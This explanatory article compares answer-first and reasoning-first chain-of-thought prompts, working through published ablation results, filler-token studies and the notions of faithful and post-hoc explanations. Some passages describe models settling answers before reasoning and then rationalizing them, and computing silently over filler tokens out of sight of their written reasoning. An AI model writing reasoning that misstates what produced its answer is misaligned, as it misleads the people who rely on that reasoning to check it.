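# Reasoning before or after the answer in few-shot prompts

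## The two orders and what each lets a model use

Few-shot prompting gives a language model a task by showing it solved examples, called exemplars. A language model is a neural network that continues a text, so if the prompt contains several answered questions and then a new one, the likely continuation is an answer in the same style. The network's weights don't change. This method often fails on problems that take several steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed adding to each exemplar a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that leads to the answer. A large enough model then imitates the exemplars and writes its own steps before it answers.

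The reasoning in an exemplar can also come after the answer, where explanations usually go. Both versions of the prompt have the same content, but they differ in how much the model has written before it answers. Researchers can compare them to separate the benefit of reading explanations from the benefit of writing one before answering.

### One problem in three formats

Suppose the prompt contains one exemplar, though real prompts usually contain more (Wei and colleagues used eight for most of their arithmetic tests). The exemplar's question is: "A shelf holds 4 boxes of 6 pens. Ana takes 5 pens. How many are left?" The new question is: "A farmer fills 3 crates with 7 melons each and sells 10 melons. How many are left?"

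| Format | What follows the exemplar's question | What the model should write after the new question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | The answer is 19. | The answer is 11. |
| Answer-first | The answer is 19, because 4 boxes of 6 pens are 24 pens, and 24 − 5 = 19. | The answer is 11, because 3 crates of 7 melons are 21 melons, and 21 − 10 = 11. |
| Reasoning-first | 4 boxes of 6 pens are 24 pens. 24 − 5 = 19. The answer is 19. | 3 crates of 7 melons are 21 melons. 21 − 10 = 11. The answer is 11. |

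Papers often call the answer-only format "standard" or simply "few-shot" prompting. The reasoning-first format is chain-of-thought prompting.

### What the answer can depend on

Most language models generate text from left to right, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe this process in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. The network turns every token so far into a vector and passes the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position take in information from earlier positions, while a causal mask blocks later ones. The network uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. One token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

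A decoding rule then picks that token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one, so the same prompt gives the same reply. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the network's computation is deterministic and that randomness comes only from the decoding rule.

The melon problem shows how this affects the answer. In every row below, the text also includes the exemplar and the new question.

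| Order | Number the model is about to write | Text already standing after the new question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-first | 11, the answer | The answer is |
| Answer-first | 21, in the explanation | The answer is 11, because 3 crates of 7 melons are |
| Reasoning-first | 21, in the reasoning | 3 crates of 7 melons are |
| Reasoning-first | 11, in the reasoning | 3 crates of 7 melons are 21 melons. 21 − 10 = |
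| Reasoning-first | 11, the answer | 3 crates of 7 melons are 21 melons. 21 − 10 = 11. The answer is |

In the answer-first order, the answer can depend on the new question and on the exemplar, including the exemplar's explanation. It cannot depend on the model's own explanation, because the model hasn't written it yet. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, make both points about their own answer-first prompts. The answer can still influence the explanation, because the model has already written 11 when it starts to explain. If it had written 13 instead, it could have written an explanation that leads to 13.

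In the reasoning-first order, the product 21 is available as text before the subtraction starts, and by the last row the model only has to copy a number. The model might not use this text, though, since the question is still part of the input and the network may get the answer directly from the question.

All of this holds whether the model decodes greedily or samples tokens according to their probabilities, because each token still depends only on earlier text. Beam search is an exception. It keeps several candidate replies and ranks them by the probability of the whole reply, so a later explanation could affect which answer is kept. Diffusion language models are another exception because, as *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes, they refine all positions of a reply in parallel.

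### The two factorizations

Here x is the new question, y is the answer and r is the reasoning. E is the set of answer-first exemplars, and E′ is the same set with the reasoning moved before the answer. The probability of a complete reply factors as follows.

Answer-first: p(y, r | x, E) = p(y | x, E) × p(r | x, y, E)

Reasoning-first: p(r, y | x, E′) = p(r | x, E′) × p(y | x, r, E′)

Only the second line conditions the answer's term on the reasoning r. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, present both products for trained models, without exemplars. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still uses both products and writes chain of thought in the second form.

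Probability theory favours neither order. Any joint distribution over answers and reasoning splits both ways, and the overall chance of an answer in the reasoning-first order is a sum over every reasoning the model might write:

p(y | x, E′) = Σᵣ p(r | x, E′) × p(y | x, r, E′)

A system with unlimited computation could work out that sum before printing anything, so answering first would not reduce its accuracy. A real network has to produce p(y | x, E) directly. Any gap in accuracy between the two orders must therefore come from the network's limits or from the different prompt layouts.

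Many papers call the reasoning-first order explain-then-predict and the answer-first order predict-then-explain. The names go back to *e-SNLI*, in which Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected human explanations for a large set of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one model, PredictAndExplain, to choose a label and then justify it, and another, ExplainThenPredict, to do the reverse. The part of ExplainThenPredict that chose the label received only the explanation, so its last term was p(y | r) and not p(y | x, r). A prompted model still has the question in its input after it writes an explanation, so it can choose its answer from the question directly.

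### The exemplar effect and the generation effect

With the three formats in hand, two subtractions split the total gain from explanations:

exemplar effect = answer-first accuracy − answer-only accuracy

generation effect = reasoning-first accuracy − answer-first accuracy

An answer-first prompt contains explanations in its exemplars, but the model writes its own explanation after the answer, so any change from the answer-only score must come from the exemplars. The reasoning-first order adds the effect of the model's own reasoning. In an invented example with accuracies of 40% for answer-only, 44% for answer-first and 65% for reasoning-first, the exemplar effect is 4 points and the generation effect is 21, which add up to the full gain of 25.

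The second subtraction assumes that the explanations in the exemplars help equally in both positions. Suppose they add F points when they follow the answers and B points when they come before them, and the model gains W points from writing its own reasoning. Reasoning-first accuracy minus answer-first accuracy is then W + (B − F), which equals W only if B and F are the same. There is reason to doubt this, because the causal mask prevents the explanation in an answer-first exemplar from influencing the vectors at that exemplar's answer, whereas in a reasoning-first exemplar it can influence them. The generation effect as defined overstates the value of writing if B is larger than F and understates it if B is smaller. The three accuracies alone are not enough to determine which is larger.

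Both effects are also net figures, so a small one can hide many answers that changed in opposite directions. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 800 school science questions, once with room only for a direct answer and once with written reasoning. The model scored 90.5% both times, but with reasoning, 39 answers went from wrong to right and another 39 from right to wrong.

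### Why written steps add computation

Computing ((3 + 4) × 2) − 5 takes three operations in sequence, because the multiplication needs the result of the addition and the subtraction needs the result of the multiplication. A model that answers at once must fit all three into a single pass through its layers, and it has the same number of layers for a hard problem as for an easy one. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues pointed out this limit in *Show Your Work* (2021), before chain-of-thought prompting had its name. If the model first writes "3 + 4 = 7", the 7 becomes part of the input, and the next pass starts at the bottom layer with the addition already done. Once the model has written the 14 as well, only 14 − 5 remains. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, a result from a late layer can reach an early one only by being written out this way, as Brown-Cohen,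 Lindner and Shah explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026).

A sum this small is only an illustration, since a large model can do it in one pass. Assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, Feng and colleagues proved that as bracketed arithmetic expressions get longer, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate them directly only if its size grows faster than any polynomial in their length. They also showed that five layers and a constant width are enough if the model writes out the steps.

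It is less clear how far such theorems apply to ordinary prompts. Kurtulush calculates that a related bound would take effect only at physically impossible prompt lengths, but still finds the expected pattern. Across three models, written reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two mathematics benchmarks and by at most 4.6 points on two multiple-choice benchmarks that rely more on recall. The experiment had no answer-first condition, so these are total gains, not generation effects. Extra length alone does not seem to be enough to raise accuracy. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) found no gain when they replaced a model's reasoning with rows of dots.

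Steps written after the answer also add computation, but only for the tokens that follow them, so they can't help produce the answer. A chain of thought placed after the answer, which Wei and colleagues tried in 2022, is therefore a natural control.

### Faithful, factual, consistent and post-hoc

Written reasoning can be evaluated for accuracy and for what a reader may conclude from it. The literature on the second question uses several terms that are easy to confuse.

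An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and argue that human judges cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful. Suppose the explanation for the melon problem multiplies 3 by 7 and subtracts 10. It is faithful if the network got 11 that way and unfaithful if the network recalled 11 from training, but a judge reads the same words in both cases.

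Readers can check the other two properties, as Ye and Durrett did. An explanation is factual if it agrees with the text in the model's input, and consistent if a human reader judges that the model's answer follows from it. One question was how many chapters an artist's most famous manga has. The passage gave 24 for that work and 64 for a different one. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, wrote that the famous manga has 64 chapters and answered 64, so its explanation was consistent but not factual. Another question was whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. The model copied their birth years correctly, 1835 and 1808, but answered Atzerodt, so its explanation was factual but not consistent.

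Post-hoc reasoning is reasoning that a model writes after its answer is settled. In the answer-first order, all reasoning is post-hoc because the model has already written the answer. Reasoning-first text can also be post-hoc, and Lanham and colleagues stress that reasoning doesn't cause the answer merely by coming before it. For example, in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked small models whether sentences about sport were plausible, and fitted a simple classifier to the models' internal activity just before the reasoning began. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier scored a case that would end in "yes" above one that would end in "no" about 96% of the time. Pushing the activity in the direction the classifier had found often flipped the answer, which suggests, more strongly than prediction alone, that the model had probably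 settled on its answer before it began reasoning.

Post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. A network might compute 21 and then 11 in its layers, output 11, and then write out those same steps correctly. Lanham and colleagues allow for this. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines post-hoc reasoning more narrowly, as steps that rationalize a predetermined answer instead of reflecting the model's actual decision process. That definition excludes accurate accounts written after the answer.

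## The 2022 experiment that moved the reasoning after the answer

Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting raised the accuracy of PaLM 540B, the largest model they tested, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school math problems. To find out which part of the prompt was responsible, they ran three ablations, which are variants that drop part of a method. In one, the model wrote only an equation before its answer, and in another it wrote only dots. In the third, the exemplars gave the answer first and the chain of thought after it.

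### The knowledge-activation hypothesis

Training leaves a language model with facts and methods that it doesn't always apply when a question calls for them. Worked reasoning in a prompt might help by getting the model to use the relevant ones. After an example showing that 4 boxes of 6 pens hold 24 pens, a model may be more likely to multiply when the next question is about crates of melons. If that were the whole explanation, the model could do as well without writing out steps in its own reply.

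Answer-first accuracy should be close to reasoning-first accuracy if reading the reasoning in the examples is enough, but should drop to the answer-only level if the model has to write its own steps before it answers.

### Design and results

One of the researchers wrote chains of thought for eight arithmetic exemplars, without tuning them, and the experiment used the same eight for four sets of word problems: GSM8K (1,319 problems), SVAMP (1,000), ASDiv (2,096) and MAWPS (2,065 in four subsets). Later versions of the paper added five other tasks: working out a date from a short description, judging whether a sentence about an athlete was plausible, planning a household robot's actions (the SayCan test set), joining the last letters of a person's two names ("Amy Brown" gives "yn"), and tracking whether a coin was still heads up after several people each flipped it or left it alone.

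Nearly all the published ablation scores come from Google's LaMDA 137B because further runs on PaLM and GPT-3 were expensive. The team used PaLM for SayCan because it has only 120 test items. A bar chart also shows the GSM8K ablations for PaLM 540B, which follow the same pattern as LaMDA's.

The table gives mean accuracy in per cent. The number after each ± is the standard deviation across five random orders of the exemplars. The last two columns show the differences defined earlier, in percentage points.

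| Task | Answer-only | Answer-first | Reasoning-first | Exemplar effect | Generation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.5 ± 0.4 | 6.1 ± 0.4 | 14.3 ± 0.4 | −0.4 | +8.2 |
| SVAMP | 29.5 ± 0.6 | 30.7 ± 0.9 | 36.7 ± 0.4 | +1.2 | +6.0 |
| ASDiv | 40.1 ± 0.6 | 38.6 ± 0.6 | 46.6 ± 0.7 | −1.5 | +8.0 |
| MAWPS | 43.2 ± 0.9 | 43.6 ± 1.0 | 57.9 ± 1.5 | +0.4 | +14.3 |
| Dates | 21.5 ± 0.6 | 20.9 ± 1.0 | 26.8 ± 2.1 | −0.6 | +5.9 |
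| Sports | 59.5 ± 3.0 | 63.0 ± 2.0 | 85.8 ± 1.8 | +3.5 | +22.8 |
| SayCan (PaLM) | 80.8 ± 1.8 | 83.3 ± 0.6 | 91.7 ± 1.4 | +2.5 | +8.4 |
| Last letters | 5.8 ± 0.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 77.5 ± 3.8 | −5.8 | +77.5 |
| Coin flips | 49.0 ± 2.1 | 50.2 ± 0.5 | 99.6 ± 0.3 | +1.2 | +49.4 |

For GSM8K, the exemplar effect is 6.1 − 6.5 = −0.4 points and the generation effect is 14.3 − 6.1 = 8.2 points, which add up to the full gain of 7.8 points. The drop of 0.4 points is about five problems out of 1,319 and no larger than the standard deviation. The explanations in the prompt gave LaMDA no measurable benefit unless it also wrote reasoning before its answer.

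Wei and colleagues describe the answer-first results as "about the same as the baseline", which is right on average. The nine exemplar effects average 0.1 points, and the nine generation effects average 22.3. The description fits some individual tasks less well.

Scores on sports and SayCan both rose slightly in the answer-first order. The rise on SayCan was three items out of 120. The rise on sports was 3.5 points, but reordering the exemplars moved the baseline by about 3 points. The dots variant, which has no explanations, also scored 61.6% on sports, so part of the rise may not come from reading the reasoning. A small real effect is still possible, and it would be expected on sports because the reasoning there is mostly facts about who plays what. The 1.5-point fall on ASDiv is smaller but better established, since scores there hardly varied with exemplar order.

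On last letters, accuracy fell instead, from 5.8% to zero in all five orders. Wei and colleagues don't explain this. The explanations may have disrupted whatever pattern had let LaMDA get a few names right, whereas dots did not lower the score (7.2%). The result is hard to reconcile with activation by reading, because the exemplars gave the whole procedure, which was to find the last letter of each word and then join them. After reading it, LaMDA could not carry out the procedure without writing the steps first, but it reached 77.5% when it did write them first. On coin flips, which have yes-or-no answers, the answer-only and answer-first scores are both at chance.

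The gain from reasoning first also depends on how many steps a problem needs. The MAWPS score averages four subsets, and most of its rise comes from MultiArith, whose problems take several operations. LaMDA's score rose from 7.6% to 44.9% on MultiArith, but only from 73.2% to 76.2% on the subset of single-operation problems.

### Equations and dots before the answer

A chain of thought for a word problem usually contains the equation that solves it, and the equation alone might explain why the chain of thought helps. In the equation-only variant, the model would answer the melon problem by writing only 3 × 7 − 10 = 11 and then the answer.

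| Task | Answer-only | Dots | Equation only | Reasoning-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.5 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 14.3 |
| SVAMP | 29.5 | 28.0 | 35.1 | 36.7 |
| ASDiv | 40.1 | 39.4 | 45.9 | 46.6 |
| MAWPS | 43.2 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

On SVAMP and ASDiv, where most problems take one or two steps, the equation alone gave LaMDA most of the benefit of a full chain of thought. On MAWPS it gave about half, and on GSM8K none. Wei and colleagues think that GSM8K questions are too hard to turn into an equation without working through them in words. In their example, a player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20. With only an equation, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. With a chain of thought, it worked out that 25% more than 4 is 5 and correctly answered 9. The equation wrongly takes 25% of the minutes instead of the points. It happens to equal 9 too, so LaMDA also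 made an arithmetic mistake.

On SVAMP, a bare equation before the answer added 5.6 points, while a full explanation after the answer added 1.2, so position mattered more than the amount of explanation.

The dots variant tests whether the model just needs more passes through its layers, whatever it writes. Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots before answering, one for each character in the equation. Accuracy stayed near the answer-only level on most tasks and fell on SayCan, from 80.8% to 74.2%. They concluded that extra computation alone doesn't explain why chain-of-thought prompting works.

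This control is weaker than it looks because a chain of thought is much longer than its equation, so the dots gave the model less computation than the reasoning did. Lanham and colleagues removed that objection for another model, with 175 billion parameters. They tested it on eight multiple-choice tasks with rows of dots up to the length of the longest chain of thought it had produced for a question, and also found no gain. But a model may also need to learn how to use empty tokens, and later work found that some models can learn this.

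### What later work found about filler tokens

Researchers call such meaningless text filler tokens. Dots can't do everything that written steps do, because they are the same for every question and so can't carry a result back to the bottom layer the way a written 21 does. The network can still compute in the vectors above each dot, but later positions can read those vectors only from a higher layer. Filler therefore allows more parallel computation but not a longer sequence of dependent steps.

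Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, made this precise for a slightly idealized transformer. With a fixed number of layers and a number of blank tokens that grows polynomially with the input length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve when their gates may take majority votes. In the proof, each blank token stands for one combination of values to check, and the network checks them all at once. A sufficiently long chain of thought lets the transformer solve sequential problems that, under standard conjectures, lie outside TC⁰. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) likewise ranks filler tokens above an immediate answer and below chain of thought in expressive power.

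Filler such as dots suits problems with many small parts that don't depend on one another. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, used one called 3SUM, in which the model must decide whether any three entries in a list of digit strings add up, position by position, to numbers ending in zero. The model can process one pair of entries at each dot, and its next layer can look for a third entry that completes a pair. A small transformer with 34 million parameters, trained from scratch, solved lists of twelve entries every time with dots. Without them it scored 66%, close to guessing.

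The model learned to use the dots only when its training data mixed rows of dots with written solutions that split the problem into independent pair sums. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy was no better than without filler. When the written solutions were sequential, with later steps depending on earlier results, the skill almost never carried over to the dots. Most reasoning that people write down is sequential, which may be why the commercial models of 2023 gained nothing from filler.

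Larger models have since gained some of this ability without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer 907 fairly easy competition problems immediately, with no written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them, and 51% when the prompt included the numbers 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer. Ellipses gave 50% and dummy Latin text 51%, so the choice of filler hardly mattered for this model. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, though that gain may have come from repeating the problem rather than from filler.

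*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied two Chinese models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of its tasks was a chain of small equations in which each value depends on the one before. The table shows selected results, all without written reasoning.

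| Test | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems (Greenblatt) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% |
| Generated arithmetic (Greenblatt) | GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.3% |
| Generated arithmetic (Greenblatt) | Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% |
| Four-digit multiplication (Baherwani and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Four-digit multiplication (Baherwani and colleagues) | DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6% | 77.9% |
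| Four-digit multiplication (Baherwani and colleagues) | GLM-5 | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Chained equations (Brauer and colleagues) | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| Chained equations (Brauer and colleagues) | Kimi K2 | 18.4% | 36.4% |

Filler helps some models on some tasks, but it can also lower scores. Gemini 3 Pro lost 21 points when the filler was counting but gained 15 when the prompt repeated the problem ten times instead.

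Brauer and colleagues also examined the network's internal vectors at each filler dot, translating each vector into the token it most favoured. In another of their tasks, the model had to add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The first number tended to appear over the early dots, the second over later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not. In a simpler task with one fact and one given number, they copied the stored state of the dots from one question into another. The copied question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the candidates for the next token, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots therefore held information that the answer depended on.

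Position mattered for filler too. Filler gave no gain when Brauer and colleagues placed it before the question, since the network processes those tokens before it reaches the question. Only tokens between the question and the answer can add computation specific to that question, and an answer-first reply has none.

Extra computation may not be the only cause of these gains. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in one model, Qwen3-235B, from reading anything before them, and the gain on multiplication without exemplars remained. It can't have come from processing the question at those positions. The filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention, or shifted the positions of other tokens.

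Claude Opus 4.5 went from 45% to 51% with filler, but it solved 90.6% of the same competition problems when Greenblatt let it reason. Wei and colleagues' conclusion from their dots was right for LaMDA and PaLM, but in newer models extra tokens alone can account for part of the benefit, usually a small part. Moving the reasoning after the answer removes both the steps and the room for silent computation, so the generation effect in such a model may come partly from each.

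### Limits of the experiment

Chain-of-thought prompting raised LaMDA's score on GSM8K by 7.8 points, compared with 39.0 for PaLM 540B and 43.4 for Codex, an OpenAI model. A stronger model might also benefit more from explanations in the prompt alone, and a single PaLM result on one benchmark is weak evidence against this.

The standard deviations in the table cover only changes in the order of the exemplars. Wei and colleagues also varied the wording for the reasoning-first prompt. On GSM8K, chains of thought by two other annotators gave 15.5% and 17.6%, and a deliberately terse set gave 11.1%. On coin flips, accuracy ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who wrote the reasoning. They didn't repeat the answer-first test with these other sets, so an exemplar effect of a point or two in either direction could well be due to one person's phrasing, though the large generation effects are much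 less likely to be.

Low baselines also make some of the results hard to interpret. Answering directly, LaMDA solved only 6.5% of GSM8K problems and 5.8% of the last-letter questions, and it did no better than chance on coin flips. If a problem needs more steps than the network can complete in one pass, the answer would be wrong even if the right knowledge were fully active, so a null result on such a task is weak evidence about activation. SVAMP, ASDiv and MAWPS are better tests because their baselines, between 30% and 43%, leave room for accuracy to rise or fall. The exemplars changed accuracy on these sets by +1.2, −1.5 and +0.4 points. These results are stronger evidence against activation by reading than the GSM8K result shown in the paper's bar chart.

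The nine tasks are also all ones on which reasoning before the answer helped. The ablation leaves out AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems on which chain-of-thought prompting lowered LaMDA's score from 25.5% to 20.6%. It also has no reading-comprehension tasks, and other studies have found that explanations after the answer help on some textual tasks.

### Whether the conclusion follows

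Wei and colleagues write that the answer-first result suggests the sequential reasoning in a chain of thought is "useful for reasons beyond just activating knowledge".

The experiment counts against the idea that reading the exemplars activates the knowledge. But a model can also activate knowledge by writing. In the exemplar for the sports task, the sentence to judge is "Joao Moutinho caught the screen pass in the NFC championship". The reasoning states that Moutinho is a soccer player and that the NFC championship belongs to American football, which leaves little to work out. LaMDA's accuracy was 22.8 points higher when it wrote such facts before its answer than when it answered first. The gain could come from step-by-step inference or from having the two facts already written when the model chose its answer. Answering first removes both, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

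There is now direct evidence that models can activate knowledge by writing. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and found that reasoning helped even on factual questions that mostly need no chain of inference. The team then replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. On one benchmark, this raised accuracy to 26.2%, from 20.6% with reasoning off. A single "Let me think." helped less, which suggests that the extra length was a cause, but no amount of repetition matched real reasoning. The team also extracted the facts that the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off. These facts recovered most of the improvement in how often at least one of several sampled answers was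 right.

The two symbolic tasks support the conclusion better. A coin-flip question contains all the information the model needs, so the model only has to keep count. The last-letters task requires some knowledge of spelling, but the model must also find two letters and join them in order. Recall is a poor explanation for gains of 49.4 and 77.5 points on these tasks, whether it happens as the model reads or as it writes. The written steps must have done more than aid recall, most plausibly by storing intermediate results.

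The exemplars may help mainly by showing the model what kind of steps to write. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022), chains of thought with invalid reasoning worked almost as well as valid ones, as long as the steps were relevant to the question and in a sensible order. Such a pattern can improve an answer only if the model follows it before answering, which would explain why LaMDA gained so little from the same text when it came after the answer. Accuracy scores can't show whether LaMDA relied on its written steps in any particular reply.

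## When explanations placed after the answer improve accuracy

Ye and Durrett ran the same three formats on reading tasks, which the 2022 ablation had left out. Averaged over all their tests, the exemplar effect was again close to zero (+0.7 points), but this time the generation effect was too (−0.1 points). Results varied widely by model and task. Explanations placed after the answer raised one model's accuracy by 9.1 points on one task, while writing the explanation first lowered another model's accuracy by 17.6 points on a different task.

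### Three reading tasks and four models

For the synthetic task, Ye and Durrett generated texts of eight short sentences. In one of them, Mary hangs out with Danielle, who is a student, and James hangs out with Thomas, who is a plumber. Two other people "agree with" another student and another plumber. The question is who hangs out with a student. The answer is Mary, and the explanation repeats the two relevant sentences. Each text combines two verbs with two professions in all four ways, so neither the verb nor the profession is enough alone to identify the answer. A model that matched only the verb would have to guess between Mary and James, and would be right half the time.

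Each question in Adversarial HotpotQA comes with two paragraphs that contain the facts needed to answer it and two misleading paragraphs. One question asks for the birth year of the journalist who established the Australian Associated Press. One paragraph names him as Keith Murdoch and another gives his birth year as 1885, while the misleading paragraphs describe journalists with similar names and other birth years. The test set contains equal numbers of questions that InstructGPT had answered correctly and incorrectly, so the model's answer-only score is near 50% by design.

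The possible labels in e-SNLI were true, false and neither. For example, given that a person in black is bowling, the statement that the person is a girl is labelled "neither", because not every person is a girl.

The prompts held 16 exemplars for the synthetic task, 6 for HotpotQA and 32 for e-SNLI, about as many as would fit. Each task had 250 test items, and the models decoded greedily. OPT and GPT-3 were trained only to continue text, while InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) and its successor text-davinci-002 were also trained on instructions.

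The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across sets of exemplars (five sets for InstructGPT and three for each of the other models).

| Task | Model | Answer-only | Answer-first | Reasoning-first | Exemplar effect | Generation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | OPT | 40.5 ± 2.8 | 40.2 ± 2.6 | 29.6 ± 0.5 | −0.3 | −10.6 |
| Synthetic | GPT-3 | 49.5 ± 0.6 | 51.3 ± 1.8 | 47.1 ± 2.8 | +1.8 | −4.2 |
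| Synthetic | InstructGPT | 54.8 ± 3.1 | 53.6 ± 1.0 | 58.5 ± 2.1 | −1.2 | +4.9 |
| Synthetic | text-davinci-002 | 72.0 ± 1.4 | 81.1 ± 2.8 | 86.9 ± 3.8 | +9.1 | +5.8 |
| HotpotQA | OPT | 49.7 ± 2.6 | 43.3 ± 4.5 | 52.6 ± 6.5 | −6.4 | +9.3 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-3 | 49.1 ± 6.2 | 48.7 ± 4.6 | 54.1 ± 4.1 | −0.4 | +5.4 |
| HotpotQA | InstructGPT | 53.2 ± 2.3 | 51.5 ± 2.4 | 58.2 ± 4.1 | −1.7 | +6.7 |
| HotpotQA | text-davinci-002 | 77.7 ± 3.2 | 77.2 ± 4.8 | 82.4 ± 5.1 | −0.5 | +5.2 |
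| e-SNLI | OPT | 44.0 ± 3.8 | 43.4 ± 1.6 | 39.3 ± 7.8 | −0.6 | −4.1 |
| e-SNLI | GPT-3 | 43.3 ± 5.7 | 48.7 ± 2.4 | 40.4 ± 4.5 | +5.4 | −8.3 |
| e-SNLI | InstructGPT | 56.8 ± 2.0 | 59.4 ± 1.0 | 41.8 ± 2.5 | +2.6 | −17.6 |
| e-SNLI | text-davinci-002 | 69.1 ± 2.0 | 69.4 ± 5.0 | 75.6 ± 7.6 | +0.3 | +6.2 |

The paper's prose presents InstructGPT's 56.8 and 59.4 as HotpotQA scores, but they belong to e-SNLI.

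### Which effects stand out from the noise

Explanations after the answer most clearly improved accuracy for text-davinci-002 on the synthetic task. Its accuracy rose from 72.0% to 81.1% in the answer-first order and to 86.9% in the reasoning-first order. The exemplar effect (9.1 points) was therefore larger than the generation effect (5.8 points), and about three fifths of the full gain came without the model writing anything before its answer. The 9.1-point rise is also several times the standard deviations of the two scores. For LaMDA on GSM8K, the exemplar effect was −0.4 points and the generation effect was +8.2 points.

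InstructGPT's gain of 2.6 points on e-SNLI is less certain. It amounts to six or seven test items out of 250, and the standard deviations of the two scores are 1.0 and 2.0 (another table in the paper gives 2.0 for both). GPT-3's larger gain of 5.4 points on the same task is also uncertain, because its answer-only score varied by 5.7 points across only three sets of exemplars.

InstructGPT lost 17.6 points on e-SNLI when it explained before answering, a drop far too large to be noise. The exemplars contained the same explanations in both orders, so the cause must be either the explanations the model wrote or the different layout of the prompt. Ye and Durrett don't explain the drop, but a poor opening sentence may commit the model to the wrong label. If the explanation starts by noting something the premise leaves open, "neither" follows naturally, even when the right label is "true".

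Explanations after the answer can also lower accuracy. On HotpotQA, OPT fell from 49.7% without explanations to 43.3% with them, a drop larger than either standard deviation, though this result also comes from three sets of exemplars. The other three models lost between 0.4 and 1.7 points. None of those losses is meaningful alone, but no model gained. All four models scored 5.2 to 9.3 points higher when they wrote the explanation before the answer than when they wrote it after. OPT had the 9.3-point difference, but most of it made up for the earlier loss, and its accuracy was only 2.9 points higher than without explanations.

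Ye and Durrett drew new exemplars for each set, so their standard deviations cover more sources of variation than those in the 2022 ablation by Wei and colleagues, which reordered the same eight exemplars. Ye and Durrett conclude that whether the explanation should come before or after the answer depends on the task.

### What a model can learn from explanations it only reads

An explanation in an exemplar could help a model that answers first in at least three ways.

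An explanation placed after the answer can show what the task asks. In the synthetic task, the bare answer "Mary" also fits the rule "name someone who hangs out with somebody". Sixteen example answers together rule this out, but each explanation gives the full rule by citing both the verb and the profession. Some models seemed to use only half the rule. Without explanations, GPT-3 and InstructGPT scored 49.5% and 54.8%, close to the 50% that matching the verb alone would give, and the four wrong answers to this task that Ye and Durrett print all have the right verb and the wrong profession. But explanations left both models near 50%, while text-davinci-002 improved with them. Seeing the rule doesn't seem to be enough if the model can't apply it before it answers.

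An explanation can also show what the labels mean. The label "neither" is vague, and "not every person is a girl" makes it clearer that the label applies to statements that might be true but don't follow. Alternatively, the explanations may only change how often the model picks each label. Ye and Durrett's results allow a partial check, because they also fitted a linear correction to InstructGPT's label probabilities, which can remove a general preference for one label. With 32 labelled examples, the correction raised answer-only accuracy from 56.8% to 61.9% and answer-first accuracy from 59.4% to 64.4%, about twice the gain from adding explanations. The gap between the two formats stayed at about 2.5 points, so a simple label preference probably doesn't account for it. With 128 labelled examples, the gap shrank to 1.5 points (63.9% and 65.4%), which is within the noise.

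Third, an explanation could help by showing which evidence is relevant. A HotpotQA explanation includes the two facts that lead to the answer and leaves out the misleading paragraphs. The scores don't show that this helped, perhaps because it is already clear from the questions what to look for.

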